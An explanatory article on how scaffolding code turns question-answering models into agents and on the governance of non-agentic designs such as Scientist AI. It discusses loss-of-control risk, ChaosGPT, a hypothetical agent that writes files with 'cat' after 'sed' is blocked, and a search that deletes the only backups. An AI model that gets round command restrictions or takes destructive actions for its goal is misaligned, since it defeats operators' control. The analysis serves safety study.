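# Turning non-agentic AI models into agents, and governing who may ask them what

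## What makes an AI model an agent or not?

An AI model turns an input into an output. Some models only answer questions or predict how a text continues. An AI agent observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. A short program can turn a question-answering model into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the next action and carrying out the answer.

Suppose a web server stops responding. An engineer copies the last lines of its log into a language model and asks what went wrong. The model answers that the disk is probably full. Nothing on the server changes until the engineer types a command. A month later, the engineer's company installs a program that automatically sends the log to the same model, along with a list of permitted commands and an instruction to get the server running again. The program runs whatever command the model returns and sends back the result. The program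 may now restart the server or delete its backups while the engineer sleeps, even though the model itself has not changed.

A query is one input to the model, here the log plus a question. A scaffold is the program around the model. It writes the queries, stores what has happened so far, connects tools such as a command line, and carries out the model's answers. The model and scaffold together form a wrapped model, which is what restarts the server in this example. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the scaffold and sets its goal, tools and limits. Here the operator is the engineer's company, but a model's developer can also be the operator.

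*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines scaffolding as any method of structuring the calls to an AI system that helps it pursue goals. Extra prompts, memory, tools and planning routines all count. The paper's example is AutoGPT, a program that gives a language model a high-level goal and has it repeatedly produce reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. A user could connect AutoGPT to GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained and was serving to the public, so the agent's operator and the model's developer might have had no dealings with each other beyond a billing account.

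### What training puts into a model

How much agency a model has before anyone builds an agent around it depends on its training. The simplest case is a predictor, a model that takes a context x and returns the probability of a statement or continuation y, written Q(y | x). A large language model starts out as a predictor of text, learning from a huge body of writing which words tend to follow others. If a log breaks off after "no space left on", the model will assign a high probability to "device". This is the probability that the word comes next, not the probability that the disk is full. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a language model's raw probabilities measure how likely a completion is, which differs from how likely a claim is to be true. LawZero is a non-profit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop a non-agentic design called Scientist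 AI.

An instruction-tuned chatbot is a text predictor with further training. Its developer shows it examples of instructions with good answers, and usually also has people rate its answers and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, object that such ratings reward an answer for its effect on the reader, which favours answers that steer people over answers that simply inform them.

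Reinforcement learning can also train a model to act. The model tries actions in an environment, such as a chess game or a simulated computer, and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. Training strengthens the behaviour that brings more reward over time. A model trained this way has practised pursuing outcomes before any operator gives it a task.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, distinguish agents from non-agents by whether they have preferences. They argue that a model of the distribution of human text has no goals, but that instruction tuning and human feedback typically give it some. They add that a scaffold can use even an untuned text predictor in a goal-directed way. The operator writes a goal into the input, and the model outputs a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written. Fornasiere,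 Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* that because humans are agents, a model that reproduces the statistics of human writing will often behave like an agent by imitation, especially when the context sets a goal.

### Three properties of agency

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues breaks agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree.

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent and have no affordances at all.
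- **Goal-directedness** is the tendency to favour some outcomes in the world over others, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that learns only to match its labels as probably as possible does not, but one whose programmer gives a single class double weight has acquired a preference.
- **Intelligence** covers knowledge, memory and the ability to reason from them.

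The authors claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, and that removing any one would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk, the risk that people can no longer stop or correct the system. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any aim, so a capable system with nearly any goal has a reason to pursue both as instrumental goals. A system without goals has no particular direction for its abilities, one without affordances cannot act on its plans, and one with narrow enough knowledge cannot form dangerous plans.

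This claim is a cautiously worded argument, not an experimental result. It covers only "most categories" of risk, and Fornasiere and colleagues say only that removing one pillar substantially reduces the risks. Because agency comes in degrees, Scientist AI restricts two of the three pillars, goal-directedness and affordances, so that one restriction can back up the other. The claim also concerns only loss of control. People could still misuse a system with no goals, for example by asking it which recipe for a poison works.

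Whether a system is an agent also depends on whether we mean the model alone or the model with its scaffold. Affordances can come entirely from outside the model. In the server example, the scaffold turns a line of text into a command, which requires no new ability from the model. A goal can also come from outside. Bengio and colleagues hold that goal-directedness requires a persistent state that keeps track of what the system is pursuing. A text file can provide that state if the scaffold copies it into every query. Bengio and colleagues also describe how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. Intelligence is harder to add. A scaffold can look up documentation or keep notes, but the ability to read a log and work out what failed comes mostly from the model. The two properties that a highly intelligent non-agentic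 model lacks, affordances and goals, are therefore the easiest to add.

An auditor can read a goal in a scaffold, which is one advantage it has over a goal from training. LawZero distinguishes explicit agency, which sits in inspectable scaffold code, from implicit agency hidden in the model. Bengio and colleagues (2026) plan to put any agency the overall system needs into audited scaffold code and to have the predictor check proposed actions for harm. They do not regard wrapping as an abuse in itself, but they require the scaffold to choose by explicit, audited criteria. An outside operator who writes a different scaffold may ignore that requirement.

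### Agency by degrees

Other researchers also treat agency as a scale. Chan and colleagues define it as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to proceed. They did not count the large general-purpose models of 2024 as agents, but noted that scaffolding can make such a model more agentic. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, point out that the traditional definition, anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, would include a thermostat. They collected the factors that lead people to call a system more agentic, rather than proposing another definition. These factors include a complex environment, difficult goals given without instructions, little supervision, the use of tools and planning, and a language model's control over which step comes next.

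On a scale like this, the company's server program doesn't become an agent on any single day. At first the engineer might approve each command. Later the program might run harmless commands on its own and wait for approval on the rest, and eventually the engineer might read only a weekly summary. Each change is small and saves time. Anyone writing a rule for "agents" has to decide where along that path the rule begins to apply.

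### From oracles to Scientist AI

People were already considering powerful AI systems that would not be agents by 2012. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied the "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even this narrow approach is hard to make safe. In the same period Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool" AI in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes better than a person can but does not try to maximise any quantity in the world. *Tools versus agents* reports that Karnofsky described both tools and agents as two-step programs. Each first calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. A tool then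 reports A to the user, while an agent carries it out.

Karnofsky found this reassuring because, in most software, a programmer can separate the calculation from what the program does with the result, and can choose to have it report the result. But whoever can replace "execute" with "report" can also change it back, turning a tool built this way into an agent by editing one line of code.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he prefers to call a tool AI a planning oracle. His later article *Advanced nonagent* divides a standard agent's work into five steps: observing the world, modeling it, forecasting the effects of possible policies, choosing a policy by the value of its effects, and carrying it out. Restricting an AI to a text channel does not remove the last step if the AI still picks its words for their effects,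 because it is then an agent that treats its readers as part of the environment. Yudkowsky also worries that an AI that only estimates probabilities might be safe but useless, because it could not choose its next thought by what that thought would achieve.

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a further, economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that users will drop the human step because it is slow. If human review takes half the time of each high-speed trading decision, improving the software can at most double the overall speed. When humans and computers played chess as teams, human judgement at first made the teams stronger, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to gather and how long to think. The essay gives examples from many fields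 but does not prove this for every task. Still, the economic argument only requires that some users prefer an agent, and those users can build one around a tool.

Scientist AI is a version of the oracle idea whose training is meant to address the objection about hidden agency. Its central component is a predictor. Each query pairs a context x with a statement y, and the answer Q(y | x) estimates the probability that y is true given x. In LawZero's illustration, the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 gets 0.05. Training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a broad prior on a fixed dataset. Before training, a step called contextualisation rewrites each unverified claim in the data as a record that a certain source made the claim, and the predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. The predictor keeps no state between queries, so its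 answer depends only on the current query. Training never rewards an answer for what happens after someone reads it, a condition called consequence-invariance. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of specified harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for such a system: speeding up science, checking the actions of less trustworthy agents, and helping researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent AI is possible. Scientist AI is still a design under development. The 2026 paper states what contextualisation must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it. It also contains a formal argument that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

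That argument covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues write that its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and their paper does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agentic scaffolds. The 2025 paper describes how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent "intentionally or inadvertently", for instance with a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then executes the answers. Including new observations in each query could give the whole system situational awareness, or knowledge of its own position in the world.

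Bengio and colleagues are concerned about bad actors who would deliberately turn a non-agentic model into an unguarded agent for military or economic ends. A company like the one with the server could also create an agent by accident. Its staff could ask a predictor which repair is most likely to work, find that the top answer is nearly always right, and have a script apply it without thinking of the result as an agent. Bengio and colleagues write that technical safeguards alone will not remove these risks, and they also call for legislation, regulation and international treaties. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise expect that access to Scientist AI will need to be restricted and regulated, even if the model works as its designers intend.

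## How does a program turn a question-answering model into an agent?

The program that restarts the company's web server repeats a short cycle. It writes the goal and everything that has happened so far into a query and sends the query to the model. It then finds the command in the answer, runs it, records the result and asks again. For a different job, repairing software that fails one of its automatic tests, the whole cycle fits into thirteen lines:

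```
goal = "Make every test in this project pass. Do not change the tests."
history = []
repeat at most 50 times:
    query = write_query(goal, tools, history)
    answer = model(query)
    action = parse(answer)
    if action is "DONE":
        stop
    if permitted(action):
        result = execute(action)
    else:
        result = "This command is not permitted."
    append (action, result) to history
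```

The program calls the model in a single line, `answer = model(query)`. The model receives text and returns text, just as it would if an engineer had typed the question. Everything else is ordinary programming. The function `write_query` joins pieces of text, `parse` picks out the command, and `execute` passes the command to the operating system.

*Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, describes a working agent of about 60 lines of code. Its loop runs any command the model returns, without checking it against a list of permitted commands. When a command hangs or the model formats its answer wrongly, the scaffold adds the error message to the history, so the model can correct the mistake on the next call.

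### Four calls to fix a failing test

Suppose an online shop's software has twelve tests and one fails. The scaffold has built up the query below by its last call to the model. The line numbers are only for reference.

```
 1  Goal: make every test in this project pass. Do not change the tests.
 2  Available commands: cat, pytest, sed.
 3  Answer with one command line, or with DONE if the goal is met.
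 4  Command 1: pytest -q
 5  Result 1:  FAILED test_cart.py::test_total - assert 110 == 90
 6             1 failed, 11 passed
 7  Command 2: cat cart.py
 8  Result 2:  def total(price, discount):
 9                 return price + discount
10  Command 3: sed -i 's/price + discount/price - discount/' cart.py && pytest -q
11  Result 3:  12 passed
```

Each call sends a longer part of this text than the one before.

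| Call | Lines in the query | Model's answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | `pytest -q` | runs the tests |
| 2 | 1–6 | `cat cart.py` | displays the faulty file |
| 3 | 1–9 | the `sed` command in line 10 | corrects the file and reruns the tests |
| 4 | 1–11 | `DONE` | ends the loop |

When the model answers the third query, it has no memory of the first two. It receives nine lines showing that someone ran the tests, saw a wrong total and opened the file responsible. The obvious next step is to change the plus sign to a minus sign. A model that had never worked on the project would have the same information, so the operator could swap models halfway. PyPI's *Nano SWE Agent*, the download page for a research agent called mini-SWE-agent, reports that randomly switching between OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 improved performance.

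Everything that persists between calls is stored outside the model. The scaffold keeps the goal, the instructions and the history. The disk keeps the corrected file, so a new run of the tests would still produce twelve passes even if the scaffold lost its history after the third call. Mini-SWE-agent, which follows the same plan as the tutorial by Lieret and colleagues, carries over very little else. It runs each command in a fresh shell, so a change of folder does not last until the next command. Lieret and colleagues have found this hardly limiting and suspect that less hidden state may even help the model.

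Commercial agents use the same method. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex, OpenAI's software agent, which may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user. Each new query repeats the previous one exactly and adds the latest answer and result at the end, so the total amount of text Codex sends grows with the square of the number of steps. OpenAI's server can reuse its earlier computation for the repeated part, so the model has less to compute. The server also lets a program refer back to an earlier response instead of resending the text, but Codex does not use this option, partly because some customers do not allow OpenAI to store their data.

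### From predictor to policy

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. A predictor Q(y | x) is not a policy by itself, because it has no goal and no actions to choose between. It becomes one when the scaffold puts a goal g and a history h into the context x and selects an action from the answers:

```
hₜ   = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)            history before step t
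xₜ   = w(g, A, hₜ)                        query at step t
aₜ   = argmax over a in A of Q(yₐ | xₜ)   chosen action
hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)                       history after step t
```

Here a₁ is the first action and o₁ is the observation after it. A is the set of actions the scaffold can execute, and w is the function that writes the query. For each action a, yₐ is the statement or continuation that represents a, such as "the next command is `cat cart.py`". In the second call of the example, Q might give 0.7 to that continuation, 0.2 to opening the test file and 0.1 to running the tests again. The scaffold would then open `cart.py`.

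The scaffold can also draw an action at random, with probabilities proportional to Q(yₐ | xₜ). A chatbot does roughly this when it generates a command word by word, so the scaffold doesn't have to score every possible command. The wording of yₐ also matters, because the action an expert would take next may differ from the action that would work best.

Q is the same function at every step. The scaffold supplies the goal through g, the memory through h and the affordances through A. An operator who replaces g turns the same model into an agent with a different goal.

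### ReAct, AutoGPT and the present form

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built an early and influential version of this loop. They showed PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, between one and six worked examples, without changing its parameters. For questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model could take three actions: search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer.

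They also let the model write "thoughts" between its actions. Formally, they enlarged the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought doesn't affect the environment or return an observation. The scaffold adds it to the context, so a model without memory can use a remark such as "I still need the year of birth" to guide its next search.

A manual review of 200 runs showed how this changed the model's mistakes. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without looking anything up, and for none with ReAct. Reasoning errors, however, rose from 16% to 47% of failures. In one frequent pattern, the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions without getting any further. On these questions, ReAct was slightly less accurate overall than reasoning alone (27.4% against 29.4%), but it was better at checking factual claims and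 beat specially trained systems on two interactive tasks.

AutoGPT popularized the loop. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released it on 30 March 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user entered a name, a role and an objective with up to five sub-goals, and the program added web browsing, file storage and a short-term memory. Like ReAct, it often got stuck repeating one subtask, which its developers blamed on its poor record of what it had already done. In an experiment called ChaosGPT, someone gave it the objective of destroying humanity, and it reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile tweets. Although the experiment achieved little, the user only had to enter a different objective and did not have to modify GPT-4.

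The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It calls the model a "stateless inference engine". In this formula, the agent's policy depends on both θ and Σ. The survey describes a 2015 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of its co-authors, as a forerunner. In that proposal, a controller learned to query a predictive model of the world.

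The basic loop has changed little. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compares language models by running each one in an agent called mini-SWE-agent. The SWE-bench website describes this set-up as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". According to PyPI, the agent's core is about 100 lines of code, and the agent's only tool is the command line.

### What the added parts contribute

Tools determine what an agent can do and what it can find out. In ReAct, the model retrieved facts from Wikipedia instead of inventing them. Codex includes a list of tools in every query, among them a command line, web search and any tools that the user has connected, such as a weather service. Codex confines its command line to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Bolin explains that the sandbox does not cover tools that the user connects, which have to enforce their own limits. An operator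 can therefore let an agent act outside the sandbox by adding one tool.

When the history outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can process at once, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. This version includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation so far. The operator's computer stores this item and sends it back, but the operator cannot read it. An auditor who has only the scaffold's records may therefore be unable to read some of the state, even though it is stored outside the model.

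Long-term memory carries information from one task to the next. After repairing the shop's software, an agent could save a note that discounts are subtracted in `cart.py`, or store a tested sequence of commands as a new tool. Ren and colleagues treat such changes as updates to Σ while θ stays fixed. They consider these updates faster and easier to reverse than retraining, but warn that false entries can poison the memory. An evaluation from the agent's first day may no longer be accurate after a month of saved notes, even if the developer has not changed the model.

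Planning keeps a long task in order. Codex has a tool that only updates a written plan, which stays in the history for later calls to follow. A scaffold can also plan more thoroughly by asking the model to assess several possible sequences of actions before executing any of them, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves.

In self-critique, the scaffold prompts the model to find faults in its own plan or result. AutoGPT prompted the model for a criticism before each action. Reflexion, a 2023 method, has the model write a lesson from an error to use in its next attempt. Such criticism is weaker evidence than a test result, because the same model may miss the same mistake twice. The shop's tests provide an outside check that many tasks lack.

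Copies are easy to add because the model keeps no state. One scaffold can run twenty loops at once, each with its own history and its own part of a task. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent could also start copies of itself through the developer's interface, or train or program another agent. They knew of no method for determining when an agent has created another. Each additional agent can malfunction or be attacked separately, and stopping the first may leave the others running.

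### Why a stateless model does not prevent this

Bengio and colleagues designed Scientist AI to be stateless as a safety measure. In their 2025 paper, they reason that a persistent state could come to hold hidden goals, so they want each query to go to a "fresh instance" of the model. In the pseudocode above, the line that begins with `append` bypasses this safeguard by saving each action and result for the next query. They expect that someone would convert the model into an agent this way.

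The method works because a program can keep its memory anywhere. One step of an agent is a function F that takes the agent's state s and a new observation o, and returns an action and a new state s′. F stores nothing itself, but the program that calls F can store s′ and pass it back at the next step. In the loop, s is the history. A person who cannot form new memories could run a long project in a similar way, by reading a notebook each morning and writing in it each night.

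Statelessness still helps an auditor because the model cannot carry a private plan from one call to the next unless something in the text or the environment preserves it. With mini-SWE-agent, the record of a run is identical to the messages the scaffold sent to the model, so an auditor can see exactly what the model was given at each step. Deleting the history removes the agent's memory of the task, but not the changes it has made to files or the emails it has sent.

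Bengio and colleagues also consider whether a hidden agent inside the model could work out its situation from clues in the query. They suggest not mentioning the AI or, where that is impossible, stipulating that it has no connection to the outside world. A scaffold instead adds details about the situation, because an agent needs them to issue commands that work. Before the user's first request, Codex adds the current folder, the type of command line, the folders it may write to and the rules for asking permission. An operator could present these details as facts about some engineer's computer and never mention an AI. That might keep the predictor from reasoning about its own influence, but the scaffold would still run the answer.

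### Closing the loop by accident

A person can take the scaffold's place. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model every morning how to raise sales, follows its advice and reports the day's takings in the next question. The shopkeeper does the work of `execute` and `append`, and every question contains the goal. The policy is partly the shopkeeper's own as long as they reject some of the advice, but if they accept all of it, the model's answers decide what happens, as they would with a script.

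Bengio and colleagues accept that a system that only answers questions may count as an agent acting indirectly through its users. They add that a prediction can change the event it predicts. If a widely trusted model forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it forecasts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there. Either forecast would prove correct, so accuracy alone does not settle which one the model should give.

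Companies can build a loop in stages without planning to build an agent. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens job applications, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and analyses how the new employees perform. A firm could begin with a model that ranks applications for a recruiter. A year later, its software might invite the top five applicants automatically. Someone might then add earlier hires' performance reviews to the query to improve the ranking, so that the results of past decisions begin to shape new ones. Chan and colleagues warn that bias in such a system could be hard to identify and become deeply entrenched.

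The loop closes only if the results of carrying out a model's answers affect later queries to the model. A simple spam filter deletes messages, but a deletion does not affect how it judges the next message. Feedback can also occur without anyone arranging it. The script that repairs the web server may store no history, yet the next log it sends to the model will contain the effects of the last repair. To find accidental agents, a company would have to trace both how the model's answers lead to actions and how the results of those actions reach later queries.

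### Is the model an agent, or only the whole system?

Researchers disagree about whether putting a model into such a loop makes the model itself an agent. Some hold that this depends on how the model was trained, not on how it is used. An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so if people plan to counteract its advice, it has reason to give different advice that still leads to the outcome it favours. An honest predictor answers according to what is true or likely, whatever people intend to do with the answer. Bengio and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that their predictor can forecast agents, actions and consequences without choosing its outputs to achieve a goal.

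Critics reply that this distinction is too sharp. A model trained to rate chess moves is a classifier while people only read its ratings. If a program plays the top-rated move each time, the system plays to win, although the model hasn't changed. Similarly, one can describe any language model as merely predicting the next word, but that description is little help in predicting what the model will do once a program runs its output as commands. On this view, building the scaffold is part of creating an agent, just as training is.

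The software repair shows how far the two positions are compatible. Suppose the operator removes `sed` from the permitted commands before the third call but forgets to update the query. The scaffold blocks the model's `sed` command and records that it was blocked. On the next call, the model may well overwrite the file with `cat`, which can write files as well as display them. If it does, the whole system has changed its behaviour to reach the goal despite an obstacle, as an agent does, although the model has only answered two different queries. By the first camp's test, the wrapped model is an agent, but the model inside it need not be.

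People still disagree about how reassuring this is. An operator can inspect, change or delete a goal in the scaffold, but that goal may lead to others. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that asking their own system for plans of action could bring back the risks of instrumental goals. They reasoned that, although its training used no reward, choosing the most probable plans might resemble maximising one.

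Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that a system may have a model, memory, tools and a feedback loop and still not be an agent, because agency depends on how the parts organise behaviour over time. At minimum, Ferreira requires perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters in the situation, constraints and feedback. For full agency, the system must also decide whether anything needs doing, whereas most current agents wait for a request, an event or a schedule. Ferreira offers no experiments to support the theory, and a developer could reasonably choose a different threshold. But the thirteen-line loop does have the limit Ferreira describes, since it starts only when someone runs it. An operator can also move part of the decision about whether to act into the scaffold, by having it query the model every minute about whether anything needs attention.

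## What happens when a model is asked what an agent would do?

On every pass through its loop, a scaffold has to get an action from a model that may have no goals of its own. It can send the model two kinds of query. A hypothetical-agent query is about what an agent with a stated goal would do in a stated situation. A consequence query is about how likely an outcome is if someone takes a given action. A predictor without goals can answer both, but the resulting actions differ in how often they work and how much harm they can do.

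### How a model without goals predicts people who have them

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the text predictor before it was further trained as an assistant. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he wants it too. David gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance of getting it. To complete such a story, the model needs some representation of what Linda believes and what David wants. The ambition and deceit belong to David, and the model writes them because they make a likely story.

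Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave an early general account of how this works. People write because they have beliefs and desires, which lead them to form an intention to communicate and then to choose their words. The training data contain only the words. But an author's beliefs and desires help to predict what the author will write next, so a model that predicts well learns to infer them, at least roughly. For an ideal predictor, the probability of an action a given a query x is an average over the kinds of people k who might be acting:

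```
Q(a | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) × P(a | k, x)
```

Everything in the query is evidence about who is acting. If the query states a goal, the model gives more weight to people with that goal, so its answer shifts towards what they would do.

Andreas tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Each unsigned article contained ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles to predict how each one continued. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth word or symbol of an article. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent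 view, since the articles it generated were divided almost equally among the three types.

Larger models respond to descriptions of an author in a similar way. Andreas cites an experiment with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. None of the prompts contained facts about the questions. Andreas cautions that such experiments show only a narrow range of beliefs and goals, not a general model of a person.

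In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) later found the same kind of inference in a model of real human behaviour. Karvonen trained a network solely to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million online chess games, without giving it the players' ratings. A classifier reading the network's internal state could still distinguish weak players from strong ones with about 90% accuracy, compared with 69% for an untrained network. The network had learned to estimate a player's skill because doing so helps to predict the next move.

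Character traits also appear very early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits, within the first 0.22% of the initial training of OLMo-3, an open language model. The same vectors could still steer the finished chatbot. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that a model would learn traits because, together with the situation, they make a person's behaviour predictable, even if that person writes formally at work and casually to friends.

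On this account, a chatbot is also a prediction of a character. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), further training produces a model that is good at predicting what an "Assistant" would say. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this picture is, and whether a model might have some agency apart from the character. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained on human feedback consistently predicted text less well than base models, and that retraining them on prediction did not fully restore the ability. An operator who asks a chatbot what a typical engineer would do may therefore get a worse forecast than the base model could have given.

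### A prompt as evidence

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worked out what this means for people who want useful work from a predictor. A predictor treats a prompt as an observation about the world and responds with whatever would most likely accompany it. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means making AI systems do what people intend). The model wrote that no single solution existed, as most real articles with that title would. When they added "ARC Technical Report", after a research group that works on alignment, the model wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present a full solution.

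The added words changed who had probably written the report, but they did not establish that it was right. Hubinger and colleagues point out that users can condition such a model only on things it could observe, such as a document that claims success, and not directly on success.

Evidence about the future can also tell us about the past. In one of their examples, learning that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. An operator can use this to get better actions from a predictor by stating that someone's attempt succeeded and asking what that person did.

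### Three ways to choose a repair

Suppose the company's web server has stopped because its disk is full, and the scaffold can take one of three actions. Action A restarts the server, B deletes old log files, and C deletes the backups. Success means the server answers requests again within an hour. Typical engineers choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the actions succeed with probabilities 0.20, 0.50 and 0.95.

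The scaffold could use imitation, querying the model for what a typical engineer would do and sampling an action from the predicted probabilities. It could condition on success, querying the model for what an engineer did given that the server came back, and sample in the same way. Or it could use what can be called consequence search, running a consequence query on each action and taking the one most likely to succeed.

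| Method | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing B | Chance of choosing C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 90% | 9% | 1% | 23% |
| Conditioning on success | 77% | 19% | 4% | 29% |
| Consequence search | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% |

The calculation is short. Let p(a) be the probability that a typical engineer chooses action a, and s(a) the probability that the action succeeds.

```
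Imitation:
  0.90 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.2345

Conditioning on success:
  p(a | success) = p(a) × s(a) / 0.2345
                 = 0.7676 for A, 0.1919 for B, 0.0405 for C
  0.7676 × 0.20 + 0.1919 × 0.50 + 0.0405 × 0.95 = 0.288

Consequence search:
  largest s(a) = s(C) = 0.95
```

If the scaffold always took the most probable answer instead of drawing at random, imitation and conditioning on success would both choose A and succeed only 20% of the time.

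These figures are reliable only if no hidden cause affects both an engineer's choice and its success. In practice, one often does. For example, backups might fill the disk in 40% of outages, and engineers might delete them only after inspecting the disk and finding that this has happened. The 95% success rate would then apply only to those outages. If deleting the backups is useless in all the others, a scaffold that deletes them without looking would succeed 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% of the time. Deleting old logs would be the better choice if its 50% success rate holds for outages in general. Imitation and conditioning on success would also do worse, because the scaffold would copy the engineer's choice without seeing what the engineer saw.

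A consequence query can avoid this error if it is about an intervention. P(success | C) is the probability of success among people who chose C, while P(success | do(C)) is the probability of success if someone imposes C from outside, whatever the circumstances. The Scientist AI design of Bengio and colleagues lets users ask about consequences in the second form.

### Why conditioning on success changes so little

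The modest gain from 23% to 29% follows from an exact rule. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that, at any single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average, with each action weighted by how often people choose it. For the three repairs, that is 0.0125 / 0.0550, or about 0.228, which raises the average success rate from 23.45% to 28.8%.

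When all the actions work about equally well, knowing that an attempt succeeded gives almost no information about which one the person took. In Russo's example, a player picks at random between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Choosing each option with its probability given success raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. Conditioning on success also keeps rare actions fairly rare. Repair C is by far the most effective, but its probability rises only from 1% to 4%.

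This caution applies to one round. A developer could train a model on its successful attempts, collect new attempts from the trained model, and train it again. In the three-repair example, five exact rounds would raise the probability of C to 71% and the success rate to 81%, and with enough rounds the policy would approach consequence search. Russo shows that exact success conditioning never makes a policy worse by the chosen measure of success. Developers already train models on their own successful answers, so a model that started as an imitator may have moved some way towards maximising success before an operator asks it anything.

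### How well consequence search can work

A program can play chess well by applying a simple rule to the output of an accurate predictor. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a network to predict these 15 billion estimates. To play a game, a short program runs the network on each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

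The program does not explore sequences of future moves, but it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Stockfish had done the searching beforehand, and training stored an approximation of the results in the network. Most positions in a new game did not appear in the training data, so memorisation cannot explain the result. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) built a network that matched earlier networks of this strength with one-thirtieth of the computation.

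Karvonen's network, which predicts what people would play, was much weaker. It won 64% of its games against Stockfish's lowest level, rated roughly 1300. The comparison is loose, because the networks differ in size and training data. But predicting human moves accurately requires reproducing human mistakes, unlike predicting winning chances.

### What the question leaves out

Of the three methods, consequence search searches the most intensively for a successful action, but its queries don't mention an agent. Someone deciding which questions a model may answer, and checking these for words such as "goal", "plan" or "agent", would find three ordinary questions about server maintenance. The goal is in the scaffold, which compares the answers and runs the best command.

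Suppose the backups held the only copies of the customers' orders. C, which deletes them, would still bring the server back 95% of the time. The question doesn't exclude actions that succeed but have harmful side effects. Over 1,000 similar outages, an agent would delete the backups about 10 times with imitation, about 41 times with conditioning on success, and every time with consequence search.

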